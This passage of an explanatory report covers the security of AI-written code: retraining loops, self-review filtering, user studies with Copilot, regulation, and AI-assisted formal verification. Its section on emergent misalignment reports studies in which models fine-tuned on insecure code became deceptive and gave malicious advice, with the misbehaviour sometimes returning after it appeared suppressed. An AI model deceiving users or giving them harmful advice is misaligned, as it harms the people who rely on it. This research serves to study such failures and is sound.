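| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama 7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model ended far below its starting point, whichever filter was used. The compile check improved the training data for Qwen2.5-Coder. In the fifth round, 90% of the accepted programs ran, compared with 33% without a filter. But the model kept learning from programs that ran but gave the wrong answer. A compile check would presumably do just as little about security, since most insecure code compiles.

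Self-review can stop filtering altogether. Let p(c) be the probability that the model writes program c, and r(c) the probability that the reviewer accepts it. The program's share of the next training set is then

q(c) = p(c) × r(c) / Z

where Z is the overall acceptance rate. As an invented example, suppose that 40% of a model's programs are correct. If a reviewer accepts 90% of the correct programs and 30% of the wrong ones, Z is 0.36 + 0.18 = 0.54, and 67% of the accepted programs are correct. If the reviewer accepts 80% of both kinds, Z is 0.80, and the correct share is 0.32 / 0.80 = 40%, exactly as it was before the review. Song and colleagues prove the general version: when r(c) is the same for everything the model is likely to write, it cancels out and q(c) equals p(c).

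A model can drift into this state because language models tend to give higher ratings to output in their own style. As retraining narrows the range of code a model writes, it rates more of that code as good. In the clearest case, Song and colleagues saw the model's scores for its own code rise while its benchmark results fell. In Qwen2.5-Coder's fifth round, only 32% of the programs that passed self-review ran, about the same as without a filter.

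Even so, self-review beat the fixed checks on HumanEval+ for three of the four models. The theory explains how self-review can fail, but it doesn't account for these scores. On the MBPP+ benchmark, the compile check did better for Qwen2.5-Coder, at 12.7% against 7.1%.

These experiments measured correctness, not security, and the main ones used no fresh human code. In a side experiment, the model kept 18% of its starting score when the team replaced 5% of each round's selection with fresh, verified programs, compared with 25% when it trained only on its own filtered programs. Companies that train on public code would have far more than 5% human code. Song and colleagues cite theoretical work by Suresh and colleagues showing that a fixed share of real data in every generation limits how far a model can drift.

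No published study appears to have tracked vulnerabilities through several generations of retrained models. The closest is *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025), in which models revised the same code ten times. Vulnerabilities accumulated, and later revisions added them faster than early ones. When asked to improve security, the models often fixed obvious flaws but introduced new ones. The models were not retrained between revisions, so the study does not test CSET's warning that insecure AI-generated code could end up in the training data of later models.

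### Reasons the loop may stay weak

Model developers have ways to keep later models from learning insecure code. Improta and colleagues' results suggest that developers can remove flawed code from the training data with little loss of correctness. Jahanshahi and Mockus propose replacing outdated files with their fixed versions, which developers could automate. Developers can also reward models for writing programs that pass tests, instead of having them imitate the training data, but this makes code more secure only if the tests cover security.

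Newer models also tend to write safer code than their predecessors, as de Moura and colleagues found, even though AI-written code was spreading at the same time. That would be surprising if the loop were strong. But the same models might have written even safer code without AI-written code in their training data. The results also can't reflect the effect of much of the code that agents wrote in 2026, because it appeared too late to be in those models' training data.

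Outsiders can't settle the question, for the reason Ji and colleagues gave. Evertz and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-4's training data only as "a variety of licensed, created, and publicly available data sources". Without knowing which code a model learned from, nobody can reliably trace a flaw in its output back to another model.

### Insecure code and behaviour outside coding

Training on insecure code can also change how a model behaves in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models on examples in which an assistant gives the user code with security vulnerabilities that the user didn't ask for. The resulting models gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and expressed harmful preferences. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and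 Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

Models in two control conditions did not change in this way. One group was fine-tuned on secure code, and the other on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change, and the models seem to have learned from examples of an assistant giving an unsuspecting user something harmful. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a later explanation by Wang and colleagues that becoming generally misaligned is a simpler and more stable way for a model to fit such examples than learning to misbehave only in code.

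Later studies have reproduced the effect, though not in every model. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), GPT-4o became worse on all six tests after training on insecure code, with deception rising by 23.1 percentage points. The same paper cites a study that found no effect in Qwen3-32B. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on bad advice in other fields produces the same effect, more strongly than insecure code does.

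The training-data loop alone is unlikely to cause emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned their models only on insecure code, while Semgrep flagged security issues in only about 1% of the functions in Improta and colleagues' training set. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* also found that the effect depends on the proportion of bad examples. The risk is greater for a company that fine-tunes a model on a small, unchecked set of code.

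Such a company might not notice the problem. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misbehaviour. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that suppression can be superficial. After further training on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless answers, GPT-4o showed almost no misalignment on the standard questions, but some of the misbehaviour came back, although rarely, when the prompts resembled the original coding data.

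## Who should make AI-written code safe

Careful review can catch many of a model's mistakes before the code is released. Ji and colleagues argue that the responsibility for checking now falls mainly on the people who use code generation models, and that it shouldn't. Some users will spend more time checking code than others. Large companies often have review procedures that catch insecure code from any source, while small businesses and individuals may lack the staff or not realise that they need to check.

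The brief's remedy follows the White House's 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy, which aimed to move responsibility for security from individuals and small businesses to the organisations best placed to reduce risk for everyone. Ji and colleagues ask four groups to do more:

- AI developers should remove known vulnerable code from training data, test models for security as well as function, and keep watching for insecure output.
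- Makers of coding tools should build in checks of the model's code and suggest fixes.
- Those who run model rankings should also rank models on security, because a high rank leads more people to download a model.
- Two US agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), should lead work on extending "secure-by-design" principles to these models. Under these principles, manufacturers make a product secure before they sell it and don't leave the job to customers.

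The strategy's principle doesn't fit AI-written code perfectly. A small company that sells an app built with Copilot is both a user of the model and the manufacturer of the app. It can do much less than OpenAI or Microsoft to prevent insecure suggestions, but only the company knows what data the app holds and who should be allowed to see it. The coding agents that Wu and colleagues tested did worst on tasks that depend on this kind of knowledge, so AI developers could take over only part of the checking.

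### How well users check

Two early experiments with OpenAI's Codex differed on how much an AI assistant affected the security of users' code. Perry and colleagues (2023) set 47 students and professionals five security-related tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. Participants with the AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to overestimate its security. Sandoval and colleagues (2023) had 58 students program a linked list, a basic data structure, in C. The assistant helped them write working code and raised the rate of critical security bugs by at most 10%. The tasks may explain the difference, since Perry and colleagues chose theirs to require security decisions.

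In a newer experiment, described in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) hired 44 professional freelance Java developers for two tasks, opening an encrypted connection to a server and letting a program read a user's Gmail account with permission. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and the other without AI. The researchers told them in advance that security would count.

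Copilot made the developers faster and more successful. On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of 22 without it, and the average time was 23 minutes with Copilot and 62 without. But nobody in either group wrote a fully secure program. On the connection task, 18 of 22 developers with Copilot and 19 of 22 without it failed to require an up-to-date version of the encryption protocol. Nobody checked that the server's certificate matched the server's name, so an attacker with a certificate for another site could intercept the connection.

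Few of the developers noticed their mistakes. After each task they were asked whether they had solved it securely, and they answered no only eight times without Copilot and three times with it. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. With 22 people per group and mistakes in every program, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. It supports the premise that users are poor checkers, but it doesn't show that AI makes them worse.

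Only two of the 44 developers deliberately raised security with Copilot. One told it to act as a security expert, but its first answer still accepted any certificate. Copilot corrected this when the developer asked it to "double check". The other asked for a security review, received sensible advice about storing credentials, and finished the task without following it. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), based on interviews and observed coding sessions with 15 professional engineers, likewise found that assistants don't apply security constraints unless someone asks for them.

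### Whether existing guidance is enough

Ji and colleagues call it "good news" that organisations can handle AI-written code within existing risk frameworks. They have a point, because a buffer overflow is the same mistake whether a person or a model makes it, and the same review can find it. NIST's 2022 framework for supply chain risk already covers insecure code from an organisation's own developers. On this view, organisations need to give that risk more weight but don't need a new set of procedures.

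The brief also warns that smaller organisations may be unable to follow such procedures. A framework can describe the right work, but it doesn't provide the staff to do it, so frameworks mainly help organisations that already review their code well.

AI tools can also overload a review process that used to work. Suppose a company's only reviewer can check 500 lines of code a day. If its programmers write 400 lines a day, the reviewer can read everything. If AI tools raise their output to 1,200 lines, 700 lines a day (58%) go unread, even though the company still follows the same framework. Ji and colleagues list whether existing practices are adequate as a question for further research.

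A later CSET report addresses part of this problem. Published in September 2025, with Ji among its authors, it condenses over 7,000 recommended practices from 52 documents into a single framework for organisations adopting AI. CSET said many organisations lack the resources to sort through all the guidance. The report covers AI adoption in general, and although it reduces the reading, organisations still have to pay for the work of following the advice.

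### What has happened since the brief

AI developers have made the least visible progress. Outsiders still can't tell whether a company removes vulnerable code from its training data. Some developers have published security results. Meta, for example, reported insecure-code rates for its Llama 3 models in 2024. But the leading laboratories don't appear to have adopted a standard secure-coding test, so buyers can't directly compare the results they announce.

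Model rankings can include security more easily now than in 2024, when few public benchmarks measured it. But newer benchmarks such as CWEval meet the request in CSET's brief only if the rankings that developers consult include their scores.

Toolmakers have done more. Anthropic added a security review command to its coding agent, Claude Code, in August 2025. In October 2025, GitHub began scanning for vulnerabilities and exposed passwords in the code its Copilot coding agent writes. An automatic scan matters more than an optional command because few developers in the Copilot experiment asked about security.

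Mousavi and colleagues also tested a routine review by reopening 38 of the saved Copilot chats and asking Copilot to improve the code "based on security best practices". Copilot fixed the outdated encryption settings in 13 of 14 programs, but it added the missing check of the server's name in only 42% of cases. On the Gmail task, it gave advice about storing secrets but overlooked three other mistakes that every program contained. The review used GPT-4o, and a newer model might find more.

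NIST published SP 800-218A, its guidance on secure development for generative AI, in July 2024, four months before the brief. It mainly covers how to build AI models securely, for example by protecting training data from tampering. It treats human-written and AI-written code alike, on the assumption that developers will evaluate all code before using it. The user studies give good reason to doubt that assumption. In December 2025, NIST released a draft update of its general framework for secure software development.

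US policy on software suppliers has become less strict. In January 2025, President Biden ordered new rules requiring companies that sell software to the federal government to submit evidence of secure development practices. President Trump cancelled this requirement in June 2025. In January 2026, the White House budget office also withdrew an older government-wide requirement that suppliers declare they follow such practices, and let each agency decide whether to require it. These rules were not specific to AI-written code, but they were among the government's few ways to make a company show how it checks its code.

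CISA's secure-by-design principles are voluntary, so extending them to code generation models would not by itself require developers to do anything. According to *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026), the agency's recent AI guidance instead advises government agencies and critical infrastructure operators on defending against attackers who use AI.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, Canada's national cyber agency, leaves responsibility for AI-written code with users. Its guide *Managing security risks in vibe coding* (2026), for organisations whose staff create software by describing it to an AI tool, says "you remain responsible for directing the work and validating the results". It recommends more review and testing as the risk rises, so a prototype without sensitive data needs less than a login system. It also warns that models tend to agree with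 the user, and advises asking neutral questions when checking code with them.

This advice is sensible but hard for some readers to follow. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security notes that these tools let people with limited programming experience build projects, but that producing secure code still takes technical expertise. As a result, the people who benefit most from the tools often lack the expertise to validate the results.

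The EU has gone further with its Cyber Resilience Act, which entered into force in December 2024 and covers most commercial software and connected devices. Manufacturers must assess security risks, ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. From 11 September 2026, they must also report actively exploited vulnerabilities, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

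The Act makes no exception for AI-written code, so a company that sells a program is responsible for its security. It does not make a model's developer responsible for programs that customers write with it. This protects people who buy software, as the US strategy intended, but it places the duty on companies that use code generation models, including the small ones whose burden Ji and colleagues wanted to reduce. The duty also gives these companies a strong reason to demand safer tools.

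### Whether AI makes checking cheap enough

If an AI system can check code thoroughly and cheaply, even a one-person company can afford it, and the case for moving responsibility away from users is weaker. The best evidence for this objection comes from formal verification, mathematically proving that a program has a stated property. Such proofs used to take experts years; verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described how Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

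The proofs build on fuzz tests, in which a tool runs a program on many generated inputs and checks for crashes. A fuzz test can easily miss rare inputs, like those that caused the overflow in the earlier illustration. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs cover every input under 64 MB for 239 of the entry points through which fuzz tests run the libraries. They establish that the compiled program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed internal check. In the code that these entry points reach, that would rule out buffer overflows and dereference failures, two of the three most common bugs in CSET's test.

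A program can meet this standard and still show one customer's records to another. This would be a logic bug, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Somebody must write the rules down before anyone can prove that a program has no logic bugs.

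Proofs can cover such rules. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to verify the code behind the messaging app Signal. They proved, among other things, that an attacker who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a program called Lean checked. But Lean can't check whether the specifications being proved are the right ones. The result depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain these specifications and a description of how the processor behaves.

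Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that writing specifications and choosing assumptions have become the bottleneck as proofs get easier to produce. Their company sells verification services, so they have a commercial interest in this claim, but the Signal project supports it. A small company without a security specialist would struggle to write or judge a specification.

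The software that a verified program depends on can also fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzz tests on a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The tests found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, which the program needed to run.

AI has also made it easier to find bugs without proofs, but people still have to confirm and fix them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had used its models to find 37,966 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94% of those real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, some without outside review, and knew of fixes for 629, or about 12%. That share should rise, because some of the reports were only days old. Still, Anthropic says human review limits how fast it can report bugs, and each report makes more work for maintainers.

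Access to the strongest tools is uneven too. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that gives qualifying security professionals advanced cyber capabilities with fewer automatic blocks. Access is restricted because the same capabilities help attackers, but a business with no security staff is unlikely to qualify.

Cheaper checking weakens the argument that small organisations lack the means to check their code, at least for crashes and memory errors, but it doesn't make them more willing to do it. It also removes toolmakers' best excuse for not checking by default, since testing for memory errors requires no knowledge of the customer's business. The customer still has to supply the rules about who may see which data, however little it costs to prove that the code follows them.
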